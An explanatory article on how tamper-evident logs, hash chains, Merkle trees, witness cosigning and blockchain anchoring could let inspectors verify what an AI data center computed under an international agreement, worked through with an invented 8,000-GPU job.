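# Tamper-evident logs and remote attestation as evidence of what an AI data center ran

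## What must an inspector be able to trust in a data center's records?

An AI data center houses many specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train AI models and run finished models for users. Its operator routinely keeps records of this work, mainly to allocate the machines and bill for them. If states agree to limit what anyone may train or deploy, the same records can also serve as evidence. Tamper-evident logs and remote attestation are two families of methods for making that evidence hard to falsify. A tamper-evident log is a list of entries built so that nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. In remote attestation, hardware produces a signed report from which a distant party can learn what software a machine loaded.

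An inspector who visits a data center can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing, so a visit cannot replace the records. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) surveyed ten such methods and thought that data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to reveal an unauthorised training run.

### A month on 8,000 GPUs

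Suppose an operator ran one job on 8,000 GPUs for all 30 days of June and declares that the job used a finished model to answer users' prompts. The same GPUs can also train models. The inspector, who checks the operator's claims for a rival state, suspects that the GPUs spent the month training a new model, which an agreement between the two states forbids.

The job comes to 5.76 million GPU-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, defines "large-scale" use of computing power as the equivalent of thousands of high-end AI chips running for multiple months. Two thousand GPUs would need four months for the June job, so it falls within the range that Baker, Kulp and colleagues want inspectors to cover.

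Two documents describe the job. One is the scheduler record, the entry kept by the program that decides which job gets which machines. Slurm is a free scheduler, common on large clusters, and SchedMD's *sacct*, the developer's manual page for the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields. For the June job the interesting ones might look like this (the entries are invented):

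| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| JobName | chat-serving-prod |
| User, Account | svc-inference, products |
| NodeList | 1,000 machines with eight GPUs each |
| Start, End | 1 June 00:00, 1 July 00:00 |
| AllocTRES (resources allocated) | 8,000 GPUs |
| SubmitLine | the full command that started the job |
| Container | the path to the bundle of software that the job requested |
| ConsumedEnergy | about 21 trillion joules, at one kilowatt per GPU |

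Very little in these records distinguishes serving from training. The job's name is free text. The container field holds only a disk path, and whoever controls the disk can replace the software at that path. Slurm can also keep the job's script and environment settings, which would be more informative, but only if an administrator has turned those options on.

An administrator can easily edit the record. Slurm writes its accounting data either to a text file, which is the default, or to a database. The text file is open to "root", the account that gives administrators full control of a machine, so an administrator can change a name or an end date in a text editor. With a database, the same person changes a row. A ready-made command can change some fields. openSUSE's *sjobexitmod* manual page describes one that modifies a completed job, and SchedMD lists comments and resource figures among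 the things an administrator may alter afterwards. Deletion is easier still, because Slurm can purge old job records and by default keeps no archive of them. These features are reasonable in a tool for running a cluster, where everyone trusts the administrator, but they make the records a poor starting point for arms control.

The other document is the software declaration, the operator's statement of which code, framework, drivers and firmware the job used. Baker and colleagues would have operators declare the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training and usage data, training code, and anything else the checks require, such as intermediate results and figures on how hard the hardware worked. For the June job, the declaration would name the served model, the program that answers prompts, the framework beneath it (a library such as PyTorch, which turns model code into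 operations on the GPU), the GPU driver and the firmware. An administrator could falsify the declaration by writing a different one, without breaking into a log. A training job and a serving job can share the framework, driver and firmware, so he may only need to change the few lines that name the program running on top of them.

### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing "serving" to "training" in the June record gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first.

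A hash function is enough to build a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. On 1 July the operator sends the inspector the hash of the June record. In September the inspector asks for the record itself, hashes it and compares the two values. If an administrator edited the record in August, they will differ. However, a scheduler record is fairly easy to guess, so the inspector could hash millions of plausible records in July until one matched. To prevent this, the operator appends a long random number *r* before hashing, sends *c* = H(record, *r*), and reveals *r* only when handing over the record.

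In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya builds an inspection scheme on this step. Devices on the data center's network record the traffic between its machines. The inspector receives only signed hashes of those recordings, and the operator stores the readable originals. Later the inspector picks a random subset of the recordings, which the operator must feed into a sealed evaluation environment that outputs only an agreed answer. The operator has a legitimate reason to keep the originals private, because they contain trade secrets and customers' data that a rival state would like to have.

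A digital signature links a commitment to the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the signed data has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that whoever used the key was honest. If the administrator who edits the June record also holds the signing key, he can sign the edited version, and the new signature will be just as valid as the old one. In that case, the record is protected because the inspector already has the first commitment and the operator cannot take it back.

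Every such check relies on an assumption it cannot test, such as that the operator's key is where the operator claims, or that the chip holding the key does only what its maker describes. Security engineers call the thing that must be trusted the root of trust. A method can shift that trust from an administrator to a chip, or from the chip to its maker, but cannot eliminate it. When an inspector is told that a record is "cryptographically secured", it helps to ask whose key was used and who built the device that holds it.

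Commitments and signatures don't stop an administrator from editing the file, but they make tampering evident if someone checks for it. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. They require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident and, unless it is also tamper-proof, to be backed by random inspections for signs of tampering.

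### Four questions about one record

The June record can mislead the inspector in several ways, and a method that prevents one may not prevent the others.

An inspector must be able to trust that a record was not changed later. For example, the scheduler might have written "pretraining-run-7" in June and an administrator changed it in August, when the inspection was announced. A commitment delivered on 1 July would reveal the change, and log structures extend this method from one record to millions.

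The inspector needs to know which software ran. The declaration names a serving program, but the 1,000 machines may have loaded something else. A hash of the record can't rule this out, because the operator compiled the declaration by hand. The inspector needs evidence from the machines themselves, which attestation is meant to provide.

An inspector needs to know whether a record was true when it was written, as well as whether anyone has changed it since. If an operator gives a job the false name "chat-serving-prod" from the start and nobody edits the record, its hash will match and its signature will be valid even though the record is false. Even figures that look like measurements can come from the operator's side. SchedMD notes that much of the data *sacct* reports originates in calls to the operating system, which belongs to the operator. A good part of the technical literature on logs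 concerns only whether records have been altered.

An inspector must be able to trust that the records are complete. The June record may be accurate in every field while a second job, on another 8,000 GPUs, was never recorded.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem by what an inspector must establish before concluding that an operator obeys the rules. The operator's declarations of how it uses computing power must be accurate, the declared uses must comply with the rules, and there must be no undeclared uses, either in data centers the inspector knows about or in hidden ones. The questions about software and truth concern the accuracy of declarations. In the June case, the inspector is testing whether a declaration of inference (running a finished model) covers up a training run. The question about missing entries concerns undeclared use of a known data center. Later changes have no separate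 category in this scheme, but they affect all of it, because an inspector can't rely on a declaration that the operator can quietly revise.

Records mostly cannot settle two of the goals that Baker and colleagues describe. An operator may log a forbidden job honestly and hope that nobody notices it is forbidden, and a secret data center has no log that the inspector could ask for. Baker and colleagues also point out that a cheat will pick whichever goal is least likely to be detected. The regime is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part, and even perfect logs in the declared building help little if the operator can put the chips in another one.

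*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which requires records that are both true and complete. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did. The inspector verifies the registry, partly by rerunning samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the June facility has 10,000 GPUs. A 30-day month holds 7.2 million GPU-hours, the declared serving job takes up 5.76 million, and the operator must explain the remaining 1.44 million. The subtraction works only if the 5.76 million went into serving, because an operator who can pass off a training run as serving doesn't need to hide any hours.

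### An operator that owns the building but fears exposure

In judging how much an operator could falsify, Cankaya assumes the worst case, a government acting together with all the companies in its territory. Scher and Thiergart also treat well-resourced states as the threat. Such an operator employs the administrators, holds the root passwords and signing keys, controls physical access, and can order staff to keep quiet. It may also have influence over the firms that design or make the chips. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own", and treats any digital chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it domestically. By this harsh standard, a signed report from a GPU is weak evidence on its own if the GPU's maker answers to the operator, and an operator has equally little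 reason to trust a chip from the inspector's country.

Preventing an operator like this from running any forbidden job looks hopeless, but its wish to stay in the agreement while breaking it is a weakness. Cryptographers had long distinguished "semi-honest" opponents, who follow the rules but try to learn things they shouldn't, from "malicious" ones, who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added an intermediate kind, who will cheat in any way as long as nobody catches them. They thought this described many business, political and diplomatic settings.

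Their definition allows cheating to succeed sometimes, provided it is caught often enough. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1, if any strategy that would cheat successfully with probability *p* gets caught with probability at least ε·*p*. This weaker requirement allows much more efficient protocols. In their own protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. With three copies and three random shares for each input bit, ε is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 0.9.

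The same logic helps an inspector with limited time. Suppose the June job is divided into 720 hourly entries, and the operator trains in 36 of those hours and serves honestly in the others. The inspector needs to find only one false hour to catch the operator, and examining 50 randomly chosen hours gives about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of doing so. If the training took the whole month, examining any one hour would be enough. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a false hour on examining it, which is most of the difficulty.

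In Cankaya's summary of the deterrence model, a state is deterred when the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state values the forbidden AI model at four times that loss, even certain detection will not deter it, and better logging would not change that. Cankaya also concedes that a state can rehearse its attacks in secret on a copy of the inspection system and use only those that work reliably.

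A hash mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which may be fraud, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. An operator that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear, but the agreement collapses if the inspector treats every glitch as cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on steps of investigation that end in a finding. Signatures help with part of this. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stricter version of the covert model, "public verifiability", in which the cheated party can also prove the cheating to outsiders. Two different commitments to the same June record, both signed with the operator's key, come close to that, because a third state can check them without taking the inspector's word and a flipped bit could not have produced the signatures.

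These authors all write about agreements that states might make, but they differ somewhat on how soon the technology could support one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated rules on data center computation as not verifiable if states adopted them then, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Cankaya is aiming for weeks or months, with equipment that costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues report one small precedent, in which the UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, using security features already built into chips. They also expect that a capable attacker could hack the current versions of those features, and that inspection methods built into or attached to AI chips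 will remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

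## How do hash chains and Merkle trees make a log tamper-evident?

The commitment to the June record protects only that record, but a scheduler keeps writing new ones. If the operator sent a separate hash for each, the inspector would have to store every hash and check that none was missing. A log structure lets the operator commit to the whole list and its order with one short value, and add entries without starting again.

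### The hash chain

The simplest structure of this kind is a hash chain. The logging machine computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so h_0 is an agreed constant, for example a row of zeros. A scheduler log with three invented entries might look like this:

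| i | Entry x_i | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 May, 22:40: job 41 ends, 8,000 GPUs free | h_1 = H(h_0 ‖ x_1) |
| 2 | 1 June, 00:00: job 42, "pretraining-run-7", starts on 8,000 GPUs | h_2 = H(h_1 ‖ x_2) |
| 3 | 1 July, 00:00: job 42 ends | h_3 = H(h_2 ‖ x_3) |

On 1 July the operator signs h_3 and sends it to the inspector. This signed hash is the log head, and it commits to all three entries.

In August an administrator changes the job's name in entry 2 to "chat-serving-prod". The edited entry no longer produces the stored h_2. If he replaces h_2 with the new value, h_3 no longer matches, because h_2 was part of its input. If he also recomputes h_3, the chain is consistent again, but it ends in a different value from the one the inspector received in July. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 can be detected in the same way. In a log of a million entries, changing the second would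 alter its hash and every later one, 999,999 in all.

As with the single June record, the administrator gets caught only because the inspector already has the old value.

### Keys that the machine erases

Entries written since the last delivery of a log head don't have this protection. In the late 1990s, cryptographers worked on protecting such entries on a machine that is honest until an intruder takes it over. They used message authentication codes (MACs), short tags that a machine computes from data and a secret key. Only someone with the key can produce a valid tag. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) applied "forward-secure" MACs to access logs, so that someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge tags from earlier periods.

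Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined such keys with a hash chain. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start by sharing a secret key, A_0. For each entry j, the logging machine then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It computes a MAC of the new chain value with the current key, A_j.
3. It hashes A_j, together with a fixed label, to get the next key, A_{j+1}, and erases A_j.

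An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key A_501. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, he can't recover A_500 or any earlier key. He can delete old entries but can't write replacements with valid tags. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can recompute every key and check every tag. If the intruder arrives just before the logging machine erases A_500, though, he can still rewrite entry 500.

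Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged the limits of this approach. No method protects entries written after an intruder takes control, because the intruder then decides what the machine writes. Cryptography can reveal deletion but can't prevent it, so for prevention they suggested hardware that can't erase what it has written, such as a printer. A machine with a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one doesn't need the scheme, because it can send each entry immediately. A data center normally has a good connection, so an agreement could require a log head every minute. Forward-secure keys would then matter only for entries written since the last log head.

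### Cutting off the end

An intruder would most like to delete the newest entries, since they record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* showed that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme is vulnerable to this "truncation attack". Each entry has its own tag, so if the intruder removes the last 50 of 500 entries, the tags on the first 450 remain valid. The trusted machine can't distinguish a shortened log from a complete one unless it has the expected number of entries.

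One remedy would be to write entries at a fixed rate, so that a gap is visible. Ma and Tsudik objected that events on most systems arrive irregularly and that a fixed rate would keep the machine from fully using its computing power and storage. They were partly concerned with very small devices, such as medical implants. The objection seems weak for a data center, because one empty entry per minute adds only 43,200 entries in a 30-day month.

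They also described a "delayed detection" attack. Suppose the trusted machine has received entries up to 400, the intruder breaks in after entry 500, and an auditor reads the log at entry 550. The auditor checks the hash chain but has the trusted machine verify only the last tag. The intruder can rewrite entries 401 to 500, recompute the chain, and use the stolen key to make valid tags from 501 onward, so the tag on entry 550 passes. The old tags on the rewritten entries no longer match, but nobody notices until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks every tag.

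Ma and Tsudik's answer to truncation was to replace the separate tags with one running tag for the whole log:

μ_i = H(μ_{i−1} ‖ MAC(A_i, x_i))

After each entry, the machine erases the previous running tag, the entry's own MAC and the key. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the running tag μ_500 and the key A_501. To pass off the first 450 entries as the whole log, he would need μ_450, which has been erased and which he can't recompute without the earlier keys. He has to leave all the old entries in place or delete the entire log, and the trusted server would notice a deleted log because the machine registered it when opening it. When a log is complete, the machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key, so an auditor can tell a finished log from one an intruder interrupted.

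Anyone who can check a MAC tag can also forge one, so Ma and Tsudik kept two running tags under different keys, one for auditors and one for the trusted server. Their second version used signatures that can be merged into one, which anyone with the public key can check. This version also resists delayed detection attacks. The fastest of the three signature schemes they tried took about 5.6 milliseconds per entry on a laptop, and verifying 10,000 entries took 21 seconds. The auditor has to process the whole log to verify even a single entry. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging*, added that a failed check does not show which entry is wrong, and proposed a scheme that can verify a chosen subset of entries to narrow down the damage.

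Software has not always implemented the theory securely. Many Linux machines keep their logs with journald, which offers forward-secure "sealing". In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in it, which they traced to a gap between the cryptographic model and how journald used that model. Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, an entry in a public list of security flaws, describes how an attacker could truncate a sealed log and resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. According to the entry, the vendor reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability.

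### From a chain to a tree

Checking a hash chain also takes a lot of data. To prove that an early entry belongs to the chain behind the latest log head, the operator must supply a hash for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put the average proof for a random entry in a log of 80 million entries at 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB.

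A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. In a log of eight entries, N1 is the hash of entry 1, N2 is the hash of entry 2, and so on. The logger hashes neighbours in pairs, so N12 = H(N1 ‖ N2) and N34 = H(N3 ‖ N4). It then hashes those results in pairs to get N1234 and N5678, and the hash of these two is the root. Changing any entry changes every hash on the path above it, including the root, so the operator can sign the root as the log head.

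Suppose the inspector holds this log head and asks for entry 3. The operator sends the entry and three hashes, N4, N12 and N5678, and the inspector computes:

- N3 from the entry itself
- N34 = H(N3 ‖ N4)
- N1234 = H(N12 ‖ N34)
- root = H(N1234 ‖ N5678)

If the result equals the signed log head, entry 3 is in the log, in third place. This is an inclusion proof. The other seven entries stay private if the operator added a random number to each, as with the June record. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 16 entries need four hashes and 80 million need 27.

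### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log under one particular head. An operator that signs a new head every day could include the true entry 2 under Monday's head and a false entry 2 under Tuesday's. Both trees would be valid, and comparing their roots would not reveal the replacement, because the roots would also look unrelated if the operator had only added an entry.

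Crosby and Wallach solved this with a "history tree", a Merkle tree that fills from left to right and holds a placeholder in each unused slot. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so anyone who has the right hashes can reconstruct an old log head by treating the slots filled since then as empty.

In the slides for their talk, Crosby and Wallach used a log that grows from three entries to seven. The inspector holds both heads, C3 and C7, and wants to know whether the first three entries are still the same. The operator sends five hashes: N12, N3, N4, N56 and N7. From these the inspector computes both heads (leaving out a marker digit that Crosby and Wallach put before each input):

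| Old head: slots 4 to 8 empty | New head: slot 8 empty |
|---|---|
| N3∅ = H(N3 ‖ ∅) | N34 = H(N3 ‖ N4) |
| N123 = H(N12 ‖ N3∅) | N1234 = H(N12 ‖ N34) |
| C3 = H(N123 ‖ ∅) | N7∅ = H(N7 ‖ ∅) |
| | N567 = H(N56 ‖ N7∅) |
| | C7 = H(N1234 ‖ N567) |

If both results match the signed heads, the newer log contains every entry from the older one, unchanged and in the same position. If the operator had altered entry 2 after signing C3, the old head would depend on the original N12 and the new head on a different one. The operator can send only one value for N12, and the inspector uses it in both calculations, so at least one result would not match its signed head. The inspector has seen only five hashes and none of the entries. The inspector can now discard C3 and keep C7 for the next comparison.

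This is a consistency proof. It needs at most two hashes per level of the tree, or 54 for a log of 80 million entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, also uses this design (Hicks 2023, *SoK*).

An inspector will probably ask for something like "every job on more than 1,000 GPUs" more often than for a single entry such as entry 3. Crosby and Wallach's tree supports such queries if each branch also stores the largest GPU count in it and the hashes cover that number. The operator returns the matching entries, plus one hash and maximum for each branch whose maximum is 1,000 or lower. The inspector can then verify that the operator left out no matching entry. Crosby and Wallach's example was bank transactions above a certain amount, but the method would also work for GPU counts. They use the same technique for deletion, so an operator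 can delete small old jobs and prove that it removed none above an agreed size. Neither check would catch a job that the operator logged with a falsely low GPU count.

### The test on 80 million events

Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times. In the resulting log, the proof for a randomly chosen event was about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. The proof was larger than 27 bare hashes, partly because each hash in the prototype came with 20 bytes of searchable attributes and partly because the proof also included the path to the newest entry.

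On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, the prototype added 1,750 events a second and signed a new log head after each. Signing took 83 percent of the processor's time, and moving it to other hardware would raise the rate to 10,500 events a second. Also moving the computation of log heads and the answering of audit requests elsewhere would raise it to at most 38,000. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 GB to 14 GB of events. The log didn't fit in memory, so old entries were slow to prove. The machine could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events but only 32 for events from anywhere in the log.

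These rates look ample for scheduler records. The prototype could log 1,750 events a second, or about 151 million a day, while the servers in the test produced ten a second. The June job would need only 720 entries if the scheduler wrote one an hour. If each of the job's 1,000 machines wrote a status entry every second, the total of 1,000 entries a second would still be below the rate one core handled in 2009. The log would then have 2.6 billion entries by the end of the month, and a plain inclusion proof with SHA-256 would take only 32 hashes, or one kilobyte.

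The prototype's SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit signatures were already somewhat weak, and the slides recommended stronger ones. By the slides' figures, the stronger hash would be 33 percent slower, but the stronger signatures would be 66 percent faster.

Speed becomes a problem when a log records all activity on a busy machine, such as each program's requests to the operating system. Zhao and Hoang (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, found that existing systems slow such machines down and lose a lot of data under heavy load. Their system, Nitro, performed 10 to 25 times better under high stress and lost almost no data. Data loss makes an inspector's job harder because an operator can delete records on purpose and blame the gap on overload.

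### An owner who is dishonest from the first day

None of these structures prevents the operator from rewriting the log. The operator holds the signing key, so it can change entry 2, rebuild the tree and sign new log heads for every date. All inclusion and consistency proofs will then pass, because the operator derives them from the new tree. At 38,000 insertions a second, rebuilding a log of 80 million entries takes about 35 minutes. The change can be detected only if someone outside the facility kept a log head from before it was made.

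According to Crosby and Wallach, a log is tamper-evident only if every log head has some chance of being audited. If the operator knows that nobody will ever compare the 14 June head with a later one, it can alter the entries that only the 14 June head commits to without being detected. The audits can be random, but at least one auditor must be honest.

Forward-secure keys don't help against this operator, because an owner who plans to cheat can copy A_0 before the machine writes its first entry. They work well against an intruder who arrives after the machine has erased the keys he needs. From A_0 the owner can compute every later key, rewrite a June entry in August and give it a valid tag. The trusted machine recomputes the keys from its own copy of A_0, so it will find nothing wrong. Ma and Tsudik's running tag also fails, because someone with all the keys can recompute it for any list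 of entries. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine can erase a key irretrievably and does so each time, but an inspector can't confirm from outside that no copy exists.

These logs protect only entries written before the machine was compromised, so they protect nothing if the owner was dishonest from the start. Kelsey himself later warned that the machine must be trustworthy when it writes the entries, in a message reproduced on a cryptography mailing list (Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006). *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a newer design for recording what AI agents do, explicitly accepts the same limit. It also notes that Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with hashes, relies on trusting Amazon as the operator. A log that relies on such trust can't help resolve a dispute with the operator.

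Forward security may still be useful in a data center because it limits what a hacker or a disloyal employee can do to old log entries. This makes it harder for the operator to blame a mismatch on one of them rewriting the log.

Crosby and Wallach never trust the logger, which suits arms control better, but they trust the clients, the machines that submit entries, at the moment of entry. A client must submit the event correctly and immediately pass the signed log head to the auditors. After that, the client and the logger can't hide or change the entry, even if they conspire. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, the clients were ordinary servers. In a data center, they are the scheduler and the GPU machines, which belong to the same operator as the log. The operator could therefore submit false entries through them, and the tree would preserve those entries like any others.

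## How do outside witnesses stop an operator from keeping two logs?

A consistency proof compares two heads that one inspector holds, so it doesn't help if the operator keeps two logs from the first day and shows each to a different party. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation.

Suppose two states, one a rival and one neutral, check the June facility. The rival's inspector can read the building's electricity meters, so the operator has to explain why 8,000 GPUs drew full power. It gives the inspector log A, which lists them as running "chat-serving-prod". The neutral state has figures for the data traffic leaving the building, which is far too low for a service that answers users' prompts, so the operator gives it log B, which lists the same GPUs as out of order. Each log fits what its reader can observe, but neither fits both the power and traffic readings. The operator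 signs heads for both logs, and every inclusion and consistency proof passes because each log only grows.

The operator may well keep a private log with the true job names, because its engineers have to know which saved model belongs to "pretraining-run-7". Outsiders can't prevent that, and can only make sure that they all accept the same log. A lone inspector who receives every head has only one log to check, so the remedies matter most when several states rely on the records, or when the inspector has to convince others that the operator cheated.

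### Publishing the head

The simplest remedy is to print the head where everyone can see it. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a time-stamping service that keeps the hashes of its clients' documents in a hash chain. Surety, the company they founded, later printed a hash in the *New York Times* every week. Showing two readers different hashes would have required printing two versions of the newspaper. But weekly printing would give an administrator up to seven days to rewrite the newest entries.

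A trusted time-stamp service works faster. A client sends it a hash and gets back a signed statement of when the hash arrived. But anyone who steals the service's key can backdate any document, as Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. The service also does nothing against split views, because it will give accurate stamps to the heads of both log A and log B, even in the same minute.

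*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) gives the trusted party more to do. Each device sends a "log notary" the hash and time of every entry, and the notary builds one tree per hour and publishes its root. The notary stores about 8 KB per device per hour, which is enough to locate tampering to within a second. For the 1,000 machines in the June job, that would be about 5.8 GB for the month. However, the scheme depends on the notary being honest. The paper suggests the device's manufacturer or a regulator for the role, and two rival states would struggle to agree on either.

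### Auditors who compare notes

If no single party is trusted, the auditors can send each other the heads they have received, which is known as gossip. Suppose the rival state and the neutral state both hold a head for a log of 4,000 entries, and the roots differ. The operator's signatures on both heads then prove to anyone that it presented a split view. If one head covers 4,000 entries and the other 4,300, the auditors ask the operator for a consistency proof between them, which it can't produce if the heads come from conflicting logs.

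A handful of governments could easily compare log heads over diplomatic channels. But gossip detects a split view only after the auditors have accepted the false log, and only if they compare heads. Syta and colleagues add that an attacker who controls someone's internet access can block the comparison. An operator could do this to an inspector using its network inside the facility, so the inspector would need a separate outside connection.

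Certificate Transparency is the best-known system of public logs. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm which key belongs to which website, and hackers have broken into some of these companies and used them to impersonate popular sites. The aim, according to a draft of the standard by Laurie, is for browsers to eventually refuse certificates that don't appear in a log, which would force the authorities to log them all. Browser makers now enforce rules of this kind. Mozilla requires receipts from two different log operators for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and three receipts for those valid for longer (Wilson 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

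A receipt is only a log's promise to add the certificate soon. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy gives logs of the newest type at most one minute to add it. According to Hicks, researchers have shown that a log server that breaks such a promise leaves evidence of having done so, and that nobody can frame an honest server. An operator under inspection would also value this protection against false accusations.

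Receipts don't rule out split views. Syta and colleagues note that an attacker with the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers can defeat Certificate Transparency (CT), because the victim sees a valid certificate with valid receipts while everyone else sees logs without it. *Collectively Witnessing Log Servers in CT* (2015), a proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would have had outside servers sign each log head so that browsers could check for split views without gossip. The proposal expired in 2016.

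### Signing before anyone accepts

Syta and colleagues proposed a method called witness cosigning. The operator sends each new log head to a fixed group of witnesses, and clients accept the head only if enough of them have signed it. Someone who steals the operator's key must then either corrupt many witnesses or show the false head to an honest one.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several current networks use, describes the exchange:

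1. The operator sends the new signed head, the size of the log when this witness last signed it, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the stated size with its own record, and verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical.
3. The witness saves the new head, then returns its signature with the current time.

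A witness that signed log A's head at 00:10 will refuse to sign log B's at 00:20, because no valid proof can show that log B extends log A. It may keep the rejected head as possible evidence. The witness needs to store only the latest head for each log and never sees the entries.

The witness must perform the checking and saving in steps 2 and 3 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if requests for a log of 4,000 entries and one of 4,300 arrived together, the witness could approve both but save the smaller one last. Its saved record would then not cover the last 300 entries, so the operator could replace them.

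Syta and colleagues built the method for very large groups. Their prototype combined the signatures of 8,000 witnesses into one in about two seconds, and the result was hardly longer than a single signature. An arms control agreement might have only seven witnesses, so the operator could attach their signatures separately. Membership must be restricted, because an attacker could otherwise enrol enough fake witnesses to reach any threshold. A treaty could do this by listing the witnesses and their keys in an annex.

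### How many signatures are enough?

Let n be the number of witnesses and k the number of signatures a head needs. For a split view, the operator must collect k signatures for log A from a group of witnesses G_A and k signatures for log B from a group G_B. Together the two groups can't contain more than n witnesses, so their overlap is

|G_A ∩ G_B| = |G_A| + |G_B| − |G_A ∪ G_B| ≥ 2k − n

Every witness in the overlap signed two conflicting heads. An honest witness never does that, so a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. On the other hand, the log stops if more than n − k witnesses refuse to sign or are offline. With seven witnesses, the options are:

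| Signatures required (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals the log survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

With k = 5, a log needs signatures from five of the seven witnesses. If two witnesses work for the operator, they can sign both logs while the operator tricks the five honest witnesses into splitting as evenly as possible, three for log A and two for log B. Log A then gets five signatures but log B gets only four, so nobody accepts log B. If the same two witnesses refuse to sign anything, the other five can still provide the signatures the log needs.

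Syta and colleagues give the general form of this compromise. To tolerate f faulty witnesses, a log needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses, and a client must require signatures from 2f + 1 of them. For f = 2, that means at least seven witnesses and five signatures. If a client requires only f + 1 signatures, at least one honest witness has seen the head, so the operator can't keep it secret, but a conflicting head might exist.

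Under this rule, some current settings give little protection. The developers of Sigsum, a free system for logging signatures on software, introduced ready-made lists of trusted logs and witnesses, which Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum*. One test list requires signatures from two of three witnesses, for reliability, and Rudberg's example of a simple signature rule requires three of five. In both cases 2k − n is 1, so a dishonest log that can divide the honest witnesses needs only one dishonest witness to create a split view.

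The formula also assumes that the witnesses are independent. The first Sigsum list for real use has three witnesses run by three companies, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three have the same parent company. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built ArmoredWitness devices that custodians around the world have installed. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the 15 devices may amount to little more than one independent witness for the threshold rule. An earlier TrustFabric network covered the logs of Sigsum and Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software. TrustFabric also runs witnesses in the cloud, but transparency.dev lists these as test versions and describes the production witness as still in preparation.

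These networks show that the software works and that one witness can serve many logs. None has yet had to withstand a state that employs the log's operator and can pressure the witnesses. Data center records may get their own standard, since an IETF (2026) draft covers a log that an operator keeps of its own signed records, with an outside witness checking the heads. Certificate Transparency may also return to witnessing, since *Sunlight v0.5.0, and a recruitment drive* announced an experimental witness function in software that runs its logs.

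### Anchoring to a public blockchain

The operator can record each log head in a transaction on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly and nobody can practically rewrite. Nobody then has to choose witnesses, and no small group of states can stop the log by refusing to sign.

In return, the operator pays a fee for each transaction and has to wait. Bitcoin adds a block of transactions every ten minutes on average, so the timestamps are coarse. Koisser and Sadeghi rejected public blockchains as slow and expensive, but they wanted to protect the logs of huge numbers of small devices. A single data center that anchors a head every ten minutes needs only 144 transactions a day.

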